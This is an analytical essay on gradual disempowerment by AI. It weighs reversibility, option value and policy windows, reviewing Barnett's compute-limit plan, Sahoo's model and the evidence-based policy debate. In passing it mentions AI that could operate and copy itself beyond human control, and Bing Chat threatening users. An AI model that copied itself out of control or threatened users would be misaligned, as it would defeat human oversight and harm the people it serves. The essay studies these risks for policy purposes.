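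The companies would have allies. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of everyone whose livelihood depends on the industry, including its employees, suppliers and builders. An electrician who maintains a data centre, for example, has an honest reason to vote against closing it.

### Costly, blocked and impossible reversal

These obstacles make reversal harder in different ways. Reversal is costly when a society can restore people's influence by spending enough. A tax agency that has replaced its auditors with AI might need 2 billion dollars and five years to recruit and train new ones, and a determined legislature could provide both.

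Reversal is blocked when the means for it exist but someone uses their power to prevent it. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists what control requires, which helps identify the obstacle. An agency may have the technical competence, administrative capacity and legal authority to rehire auditors but lack the political support. An election or a scandal could bring that support within months, while missing competence would take much longer to rebuild.

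A society has passed a point of no return only when reversal is impossible, meaning that no feasible action by anyone would work. This might happen because nobody could reconstruct how the agency used to function, or because the AI systems that ran it could defeat every attempt to replace them.

In practice, people may not be able to tell a blocked reversal from an impossible one. An obstacle that has lasted for forty years looks permanent to those who grew up with it, yet revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. What counts as feasible also changes, since governments at war accept sacrifices they would have called absurd a year earlier. The distinction still affects the fourth step. Collingridge gives evidence that reversal is costly, and Pierson explains why it is often blocked as well. Neither shows that people will permanently lose the ability to recover their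 influence.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. Large companies had gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

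These figures count users but don't measure dependence. A bakery that asks a chatbot to improve its advertisements and an insurer that has closed its claims department may both count as users, but only the insurer would struggle to stop using AI. McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Many companies could probably have stopped using AI without much difficulty, though the speed of adoption suggests this may not last.

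Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 percent more than the $410 billion of the year before. Barnett observes that investors in data centres are counting on AI continuing to improve. Spending on this scale gives the companies and their lenders a strong reason to oppose restrictions, but it does not show that anyone else depends on the data centres. If demand fell short of expectations, shareholders would lose a great deal of money, but hospitals and courts would carry on as before.

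Barnett reports one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics of the industry. Such funding, like campaign donations and lobbying, is evidence of what companies want, but not of whether they get it. A company may spend a lot because it expects to lose, or very little because it already has the legislature's support. Political spending would therefore be a poor measure of how much influence people have lost, even if every payment were public.

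### Sahoo's model of irreversible loss

Sahoo makes a much stronger claim about where this leads. His simulation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, published in March 2026, rests on this equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − dD − a)

Here C(t) is an institution's capacity to challenge AI in year t, and D is the share of its decisions that it delegates. Full delegation reduces capacity by a fraction d = 0.08 each year, and disuse reduces it by a further a = 0.09. If an institution starts with a capacity of 100, delegates all its decisions and does not use its skills, its capacity falls to 83 after one year, 39 after five, 16 after ten and 6 after fifteen.

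These values produce Sahoo's main estimate of 15 to 20 years until the point of no return. With d at 0.03 and a at 0.02, the point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years, and with both at 0.15 it comes after 8 to 12 years. A range of 8 to 50 years gives little help with timing, because a government would have to act during its current term if it believed the lower figure but could leave the matter to later governments if it believed the higher one.

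He defines the point of no return as a level of capacity below which rebuilding cannot compete with AI for money, but he doesn't give a number. If an institution delegated everything and stopped using its own capacity from the start, it would have 8 to 13 percent of that capacity left at the times he gives for the slow case and 1 to 6 percent in the other two, so no single threshold fits all three. His simulated institutions may begin by delegating less, which would change these percentages, but other researchers cannot check the results without the threshold.

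Such an institution would be blocked even on Sahoo's description. It fails to rebuild because the investment looks like a poor use of money, but governments sometimes make poor investments for reasons they consider more important. They keep armies in peacetime and pay farmers to grow food that would be cheaper to import.

A more serious flaw is that the equation has no term for recovery. An institution that delegates only 30 percent of its decisions and keeps its staff practised still loses 2.4 percent of its capacity a year. Half is gone after about 29 years, and the decline continues towards zero. This conflicts with Sahoo's claim that strong institutions can hold their position. The equation also cannot produce the recovery he reports when institutions adopt all his proposed reforms.

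Real institutions hire and train people. A simple way to represent this is to add the term gC(1 − C) to the right-hand side of the equation. Rebuilding is then slow when few skilled people remain to teach others, or when there is little left to restore. This term and the value of 0.25 used for g below serve only to show how much depends on the hiring and training that Sahoo left out. Neither comes from his work or from data.

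With full delegation and disuse, capacity stops changing when rebuilding equals the loss:

0.25 × (1 − C) = 0.17, so C = 0.32

The institution still loses about two thirds of its capacity, but then the decline stops. If a crisis had reduced it to 5 percent, it would recover towards 32 percent, but would take about twenty years to reach 15 percent. If g were less than 0.17, capacity would fall to zero as in the original equation, and an institution that delegated everything might well see no reason to train anyone. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on whether institutions can rebuild skills faster than they lose them, which Sahoo's equation rules out by assumption.

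His values for d and a also need independent checking. He derives a loss of roughly 8 to 12 percent a year from research in which unpractised mental skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month, but even 10 percent a month compounds to about 72 percent over a year. One study he cites for this decline is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which suggests the opposite finding. Until someone verifies the values, his dates illustrate how the equation behaves but cannot serve as forecasts.

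### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks more narrowly whether major governments could still stop the development of more advanced AI if they decided it had become too dangerous.

Barnett considers a plan in which governments ban the training of AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. He then identifies fifteen developments that would make the plan harder to carry out, and judges how difficult each would be to reverse.

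| Barnett's judgment | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
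| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new methods of building or running AI; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people |

Most of the developments in the last row involve knowledge or software that already exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but a finished model can run on a few. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a government announced that it had deleted a dangerous model, other governments could not reliably confirm that no copy remained.

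Better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on about 400 chips after five years. At the higher rate, fewer than 30 chips would be enough after two years. Inspectors could find a facility with 100,000 chips from its electricity use, but one with fewer than 30 might fit in an office.

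Barnett's ranking is less discouraging about the social changes that matter most for gradual disempowerment. He considers the influence of AI companies reversible and society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, but puts neither in the last row. These are his own judgments, and he rates each development separately even though many interact. He notes that company influence and social dependence make each other worse. If a government limited political donations, for example, voters who relied on AI every day might still oppose its next restriction.

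Barnett's question also differs from the one that gradual disempowerment raises. He describes the possible loss of one important remedy, the ability to slow down the AI that replaces people. Under his plan, people could keep using existing AI systems that were not catastrophically dangerous. A government could therefore retain complete control over the training of new models while its courts and schools handed more and more decisions to old ones. It might also lose control over training but still require a human judge to decide every case.

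When Barnett wrote, governments still had some advantages. A few factories made almost all the most advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power was in relatively few large data centres. He also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties suggest that governments can sometimes agree to what recently seemed politically impossible.

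He does not claim to know when it would be too late. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict, before a model is trained, exactly what it will be able to do. Governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it, so he recommends that they prepare early, while preparation requires few resources. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is not evidence that society is close to the point of no return.

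### Resistance and differences between countries

Barnett mentions that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. Jedlička makes this possibility central to his August 2026 critique, arguing that people harmed by a technology have repeatedly organized against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI in film and television.

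Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could become stronger than these precedents suggest. Many workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than textile workers were. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Movements can stay small for years and then grow quickly, so the weakness of today's protests is a poor guide to later resistance.

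If Jedlička is right, late action could be stronger than early action, although he does not draw this conclusion himself. In 2026 a party that promised to bring back human caseworkers would find few voters who had lost anything because of AI, but twenty years later it might find millions. The fourth step accounts only for the growth of the interests that defend AI, but the number of people with a reason to oppose them would have grown too.

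Anger does not give people leverage, however. A writers' strike puts pressure on studios only as long as the studios need writers. Suppose a protest movement's strength is the percentage of people who support it multiplied by the fraction of essential work that people still do. With 10 percent support and people doing nine-tenths of the work, its strength is 9. With 40 percent support and half the work, it rises to 20. With 60 percent support and a tenth of the work, it falls to 6. This invented example shows how resistance could grow for years and still come too late.

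Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite revolt and the Swing Riots were often brief, and that suppressing an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated policing to make suppression easier.

Organizations that already represent people might help them keep their influence. Increasing returns can entrench these organizations just as they entrench a technology, since members stay because others do and leaders learn from experience. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that share if they admitted only men or only women. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 10 were still above that level about a century later. Unions and professional associations that are strong when AI arrives could therefore remain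 strong for some time, provided their members still have work to withhold.

Jedlička also objects that countries are unlikely to follow the same path. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, which may help it absorb job losses. The Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. However, tight control in China could preserve the party's influence over AI without giving citizens more influence.

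Differences between countries could still keep a reversal possible. If one country no longer has people who can run a tax office without AI but its neighbour does, it can hire the neighbour's auditors to train new staff and copy the neighbour's working system. A reversal that no country could manage alone might then be feasible but expensive, unless competition had already pushed every country to give up the same skills.

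## When waiting for more evidence pays

If acting late is harder than acting early but still possible, a government has to weigh what it would learn by waiting against what it would lose in the meantime. Economists studied this choice in environmental policy long before anyone applied it to AI. They found that irreversibility can be a reason to act early or to wait, depending on what people couldn't undo.

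### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much later generations will value it. Since a developed wilderness can't be restored, preserving it has an option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

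Suppose a resort would be worth 60, and the wilderness will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The wilderness is worth 50 on average, so a government that must decide today should build. But if it will learn the true value in ten years, it can wait, then keep a valuable wilderness or build on a worthless one. The average result is 80, halfway between 100 and 60. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the resort's value by more than 40.

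Handing decisions to AI, like building the resort, is hard to reverse. A ministry will struggle to go back after dismissing its caseworkers, but it can still replace them next year if it keeps them now. It therefore has a reason to keep them a little longer even if replacing them looks slightly better on average.

The OECD explains that this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the ministry would know no more in five years than it does today, keeping the caseworkers would only postpone the same guess. The doubts about whether people will learn much about gradual disempowerment by waiting are therefore also reasons to doubt that there is much option value.

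The value of waiting also depends on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they developed anything. This is only partly true of AI, because a hospital learns how software affects its doctors' judgment by using it. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, reports similarly that higher emissions now can have some value because they reveal more about how the climate responds. A country that kept AI out of every hospital would keep its options open but give up much of the evidence it was waiting for. Trials in a few hospitals could provide some of that evidence while the others kept their staff.

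### Two irreversibilities

Spending to prevent harm can be irreversible too. A power station that installs scrubbers to remove sulphur from its smoke can't recover the money if acid rain later proves less harmful than people feared. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls this a sunk cost, and it favours waiting. Irreversible damage favours acting, because a government that waits may lose the chance to prevent it. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting tension between polluting less today in case the damage is permanent and spending less on controls in case they prove unnecessary.

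Repealing a rule on AI does not recover the money and time already lost to it. If a country kept AI out of its tax office for a decade and the danger turned out to be imaginary, it could lift the restriction but would already have missed ten years of cheaper administration. The restriction might also remain after it had stopped being useful, since inspectors and compliance firms would have a reason to defend it.

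When damage is permanent, a government has to worry about bad news, because it can relax a strict rule if the danger proves small but can't repair the damage if the danger proves large. When the costs of control are permanent, it has to worry about good news, because it can't recover those costs if the danger proves small. Pindyck calls these the "bad-news principle" and the "good news principle". A wider range of possible outcomes is therefore not enough to show whether a government should act early or wait.

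Pindyck adds that irreversible harm should change today's decision if it might later stop people from doing something they want. Irreversibility can matter even without that risk, because a small correction now may avoid a later one that is twice as large and more than twice as expensive. In one of Kolstad's climate simulations, however, the permanence of the damage made no difference. Temperatures rose slowly enough that governments could always cut emissions a little more, so only the sunk cost of equipment mattered, and the best policy cut emissions less at first. The same reasoning would apply to gradual disempowerment if people could always take back a few more decisions from AI. It would fail if there were a point of no return, after which people might want to recover influence but be unable to.

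Pindyck's 1998 model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. The harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time, and a government can permanently end emissions at a fixed price. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend paying when the expected harm avoided equals that price. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm is greater by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ is given by

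γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait, and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates. With r at 4 percent a year, the factor is about 1.4 when σ is 10 percent, 2 when it is 20 percent and 3.7 when it is 40 percent. A very uncertain harm might therefore have to look nearly four times as bad as the cure before the government should act.

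This result depends on the assumption in Pindyck's basic model that ending emissions costs the same however long the government waits, and that the policy always works. Collingridge would have rejected that assumption. The model also treats the whole cost as sunk, so its case for waiting applies less to a measure that a government can cancel cheaply.

The possibility of catastrophe can justify either more or less restraint. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution might end all human welfare. If the chance of this is the same however much people pollute, restraint gains them nothing and they should pollute more while they can. If the chance rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. If it rises only slowly, the best policy could be to pollute either more or less. Tsur and Zemel found a strong case for caution when pollution triggers disaster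 at an unknown critical level.

Gradual disempowerment could fit either pattern. A small country might lose its influence because of what larger countries do, in which case giving up AI would make it poorer without making it safer. But if each ministry that delegates its work to AI brings a society closer to an unknown point of no return, restraint has a clear benefit. Pindyck warns that the climate studies largely assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from data, and the same caution applies to gradual disempowerment.

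### A worked example

Pindyck's basic model doesn't account for the possibility that late action will cost more or fail, so this invented example includes both. A government believes there is a 30 percent chance that delegating public decisions to AI will cause a serious loss of human influence. It rates this harm at 100, in arbitrary units, since only relative sizes affect the choice.

If the government never acts, its expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it acts now, it pays 10 and has a 50 percent chance of preventing the harm, since it doesn't yet know which measure will work. The expected cost is

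10 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 25

Acting now is therefore better than never acting, although the measure fails half the time. The government could also wait for perfect evidence and act only if the harm is really coming. It would avoid paying for an unnecessary policy, but entrenchment would have raised the price of action to 30. If late action succeeds with probability q, the expected cost is

0.3 × [30 + (1 − q) × 100] = 39 − 30q

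The expected cost of waiting is less than 25 only if q is above 0.47. It is 21 when q is 0.6 and 27 when q is 0.4. If q is below 0.3, late action costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent, so even a perfectly informed government would do nothing and face the original expected cost of 30.

Now suppose the government can spend 4 today to keep q at 0.8. It might pay retired caseworkers to train a small reserve and keep a working procedure that doesn't need AI. The expected cost falls to 4 + 39 − 24 = 19, the lowest of any plan so far. If preparation cost 10 instead of 4, this plan would be only as good as acting now.

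Perfect evidence is unrealistic, however. Suppose the evidence reveals only 60 percent of harmful cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless ones. In 100 such situations, 30 would be harmful and 70 harmless:

| What happens | Cases | Cost per case | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The government prepares | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| The evidence reveals the harm and the government acts late | 18 | 50 | 900 |
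| The evidence misses the harm | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| A false alarm leads to unnecessary action | 7 | 30 | 210 |
| All costs | | | 2,710 |

The average is 27.1, so the plan is now worse than acting at once. Most of the increase comes from harm that the evidence misses. Without any false alarms, the plan would average 25, the same as acting at once. With the false alarms, preparing and waiting is better only if the evidence reveals more than 74 percent of harmful cases. This calculation doesn't show whether any real indicator is that reliable.

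### What the example leaves out

Nobody knows that the probability of harm is 30 percent. Gradual disempowerment involves deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people can't agree on the probabilities or even on a complete list of what might happen. A government can still check whether its choice depends on the number it picked:

| Expected cost if the probability of harm is | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
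| Never act | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Act now | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Prepare, then wait for perfect evidence | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| Prepare, then wait for evidence that reveals 60% of harmful cases | 13.7 | 27.1 | 40.5 |

Preparing and waiting is the best plan in every column if the evidence will be perfect, but it is never the best with the weaker evidence, because doing nothing is better below 20 percent and acting now is better above it. In this example, a government could learn more about what to do by finding out how good its evidence might become than by arguing over whether the probability of danger is 30 or 50 percent.

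The size of the harm is just as uncertain, but it has little effect on the timing. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, q would have to be above 0.50, rather than 0.47, for waiting for perfect evidence to be better than acting now. The cost of either policy would then hardly matter, so the government should choose whichever was more likely to work. A terrible outcome is a reason to act early only if late action would probably be less effective.

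The example makes waiting look better than it is. It leaves out the influence people lose during the wait, and it treats the quality of the evidence and the chance that late action succeeds as independent. In practice both could decline together, because the caseworkers who could take back a ministry's decisions are often the people who would notice that something had gone wrong.

The example also assumes that the government will want the same things later. A state that has come to depend on revenue from automated firms might no longer value its citizens' lost influence at 100. Even with excellent evidence and the means to act on it, the state could decide that fixing the problem wasn't worth 30.

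The example also leaves out some reasons to wait. A wrong early measure might discredit the whole subject, and the cost of 10 for acting now might not include all the benefits the government gives up by restricting AI. The government could also combine the plans by taking a cheap measure now and a stronger one later.

Good evidence can also change what companies do. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how carefully a regulator tests before they decide how safe to be. A regulator that is likely enough to detect unsafe behaviour deters it, so its tests are valuable even if it rarely catches anyone. Bova and colleagues recommend that governments pay private regulators unless the regulators miss something they should have found. Paying them only for catching offenders would weaken their incentive to be vigilant, since a vigilant regulator would soon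 have few offenders to catch.

In the model, regulation slows harmless development if the danger is low and companies gain a lot of speed by skipping precautions. The model also deals with behaviour that a regulator can recognize as unsafe, whereas a ministry that replaces its last caseworker with AI may not have violated any existing standard.

### How fast AI improves and how long laws take

Whether late action succeeds depends partly on how much changes while legislators are working. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in their evidence review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to make.

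METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures this improvement by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later model Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

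Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. By February 2025, Canada's AI and Data Act, introduced in 2022, had failed, and a Brazilian bill from 2023 had passed the senate but was not yet law. Executive orders are quicker than laws to issue and to undo. President Biden signed one on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later.

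If a legislature spent three years on a law and the time horizon kept growing at a constant rate, the horizon would become about 50 times as long at the rate since 2019, about 380 times as long at the UK institute's rate, and about 5,000 times as long at METR's faster rate. These figures differ too much to plan with, and they mainly show that a legislature can't know what kind of AI its law will apply to.

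The measurements also have limits. In March 2026, a correction to METR's method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The latest measurements are therefore weak evidence of whether the pace has continued. The tasks are also mostly in software and similar technical work, where success is easy to check, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to a court.

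More importantly, a time horizon measures what AI can do, but people lose influence when organizations use it. A model that could do a week of a caseworker's job has no effect on a welfare office that doesn't use it. Legislators have to keep up with adoption, which may be much slower than technical progress.

Even if adoption is slow, a law can still be out of date by the time it takes effect. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which these rules don't count. A rule about who makes a decision, such as a requirement that a judge be able to overrule the software, would depend less on how engineers built the model.

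### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on weak evidence may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives an example of each mistake: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001, and governments worldwide have struggled to deal with social media after two decades of inaction. The report does not recommend a policy, and others who describe the problem in much the same way disagree about what to do.

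Some want strong evidence before governments impose strong rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, takes a more limited position. It asks for a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt a "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for modest measures on weaker evidence.

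Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from obtaining it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but is a reason to require the label.

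They propose fifteen such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after its release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and partly adopted five. Britain and Canada had adopted only one, a national institute to study AI risks. In the worked example, these measures would mainly help a government detect more of the harmful cases and would do less to keep late action effective, which also requires trained staff and working alternatives.

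Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased towards what companies choose to reveal and what researchers find easy to measure. Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant released in 2023, sometimes threatened users, but the company never published a report explaining why. Standard legal advice warns companies against keeping written records of dangers that could be used against them in court, so a regulator could wait a long time for such evidence to appear.

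A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations and stated that the views were their own. Such ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong. Some industries have probably also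 asked for more evidence when the evidence was weak.

The strongest reason to think there is time to wait comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. Factories took about forty years to gain the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make institutions more resilient than restrict AI development, and they support collecting better evidence in the meantime.

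They would also object to the worked example. Their book *AI Snake Oil* argues that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), because there are no past data to check the estimate against. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 30 percent as a measurement. But a government that refuses to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to pay for precautions, and not paying makes sense only if it thinks the danger is small or the precautions are poor.

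Casper and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, want governments to gather evidence now, but the two groups disagree about how fast AI will spread into important decisions. If a typical ministry needs fifteen years to replace its caseworkers with AI, a law that takes three years can still arrive in time. If competition or a budget crisis makes the ministry replace them in two, the law will arrive too late. The adoption figures for 2026 don't settle the disagreement, since they show how many firms use AI but not how many depend on it. An average could also hide the cases that matter most, because a country might adopt AI slowly in its hospitals and quickly in its tax office.

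Another open question is whether people will notice the harm without new reporting rules. Institutions can adapt to a flood of AI-written fraud because victims complain and banks lose money. Relative disempowerment may produce no such complaints, so even a slow process could go too far before anyone responds.

The fifteen measures would only partly close this gap. Most of them apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, but those companies may not know whether a council still lets its housing officers overrule the software. The council knows, so a government that wanted this evidence would also have to require it from organizations that use AI.

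## Critical junctures and policy windows

A government cannot always act when it wants to, and acting does not become steadily harder over time. A bill may have no chance for ten years and then pass in a month because an election or a scandal has removed the obstacles. A government that wants to prevent gradual disempowerment may therefore have to wait for an opportunity after it has the evidence, or act on one before it has the evidence.

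### Junctures, tipping points and windows

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period has to be short compared with its legacy, so ten years could be a critical juncture for an institution that then lasts a century, but not for something that happens the following year. Choices also have to matter more during the period than before or after it. The economy, existing organizations and prevailing beliefs leave leaders with few options beforehand, and path dependence makes the option they choose hard to abandon afterwards.

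A period can be critical for one institution and ordinary for another, so Capoccia and Kelemen ask researchers to specify which institution they mean. An upheaval that transforms a country's political parties may leave its courts untouched. The years when schools decide whether pupils may use AI in exams could shape education for decades without affecting who settles tax disputes. The claim that AI has brought all of society to a critical juncture is too vague to help anyone decide when to act.

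A critical juncture can end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen call it a near miss when leaders seriously consider an alternative and narrowly reject it. Capoccia had earlier studied European democracies between the world wars, including some that survived crises that could have destroyed them. If he had studied only the democracies that collapsed, he would have missed the decisions that saved the others.

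Capoccia and Kelemen also doubt that small accidents usually decide the outcome. In one of Brian Arthur's illustrations of increasing returns, chance decides which side of the road drivers on an island use. In much of Europe, however, politicians chose the side. Paris introduced a rule to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it. Gradual disempowerment looks more like the island example, because thousands of firms and ministries each decide separately to use AI. A government could still set one rule for all of them, as Paris did for drivers.

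A tipping point differs from a critical juncture. Suppose a tax agency has 400 auditors, and each year 20 retire and software takes over their work. After fifteen years only 100 are left, too few to run a training course, and most of them soon leave for other jobs. The collapse is sudden, but its cause built up over fifteen years. Capoccia and Kelemen explain that such a cause makes the outcome steadily more likely, so no brief period stands out as the time when decisions mattered. The agency could have prevented the collapse by hiring auditors in either the fifth year or the fourteenth.

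The same agency would face a critical juncture if a scandal brought down the government and a new parliament had a year to design a tax system that might last fifty years. It would have a policy window if the next budget offered a chance to fund 50 trainee auditors. A policy window is an opportunity to adopt a particular proposal, however long the result lasts, and the following year's budget might cut the trainees' funding. A critical juncture leaves a lasting legacy even if parliament restores the old system.

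### How a policy window opens and shuts

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, explain that Kingdon wanted to understand how governments make policy when people can see the same problem in several ways. He described three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that officials, researchers and campaigners develop. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

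These streams can develop in any order. A researcher may spend years on a proposal that addresses no problem anyone cares about, and a new government may take office with a large majority and few policy ideas. A window opens when somebody can bring together a problem, a workable proposal and political support. The proposal usually has to exist already, because politicians often turn to other issues before anyone can write a good law from scratch.

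According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, policy windows open when people discover a problem or redefine an old one, or when the government or the national mood changes. Some openings are predictable, such as those that come with scheduled elections. Windows close when the crisis passes, an important official leaves, no single proposal wins enough support, or people believe the problem has gone away. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that they can close before anyone has enough evidence for a workable solution. Ignorance can therefore leave supporters with nothing to propose when politicians are willing to listen, as well as lead a government to choose the wrong measure.

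Gradual disempowerment is weak in all three streams. Rising incomes can hide the problem, researchers have no complete plan to offer, and most of the voters who might demand action haven't yet lost anything they can point to. A window may be most likely to open if someone redefines an existing problem. Many people already worry that AI will take their jobs. If a politician persuaded them that workers who lose their jobs also lose their leverage over the state, parliament could take up the subject without a disaster happening first.

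A new product can also open a policy window. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, writes that the sudden popularity of generative AI in late 2022 surprised European policymakers who had been working on AI for years. They quickly revised the EU's AI Act, and several governments founded AI safety institutes, even though government institutions usually need years to act.

Schiff finds that rules on AI concentrate on bias, privacy, transparency and safety, partly because engineers and auditors can turn these aims into tests. Broader aims, such as protecting meaningful work or human wellbeing, appear in official documents but rarely in enforceable rules. An audit might establish that a hiring program treats men and women equally without anyone asking whether a person should make the decision instead. A policy window for AI in general could therefore easily close without producing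 any measure to preserve human influence.

### One plague, two outcomes

The same shock can lead countries in opposite directions. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) illustrates this with an example from *Why Nations Fail*, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the 1300s the Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. In Eastern Europe lords used their power to hold pay down, and serfdom grew stronger. In Western Europe workers became more powerful, which weakened feudalism. The contrast was not complete, since England's Parliament also tried to limit wages in 1351, with little lasting success. Western lords may have wanted much the same as Eastern ones but been less able to enforce it.

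*Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later review of this research, notes that Acemoglu and Robinson define a critical juncture as a major event, or a combination of factors, that disrupts the balance of power in a nation. In their account, the shock magnifies small differences between countries' institutions, and the countries diverge. Conditions before the shock largely determine the result. Capoccia and Kelemen give more weight to what leaders decide while the outcome is open.

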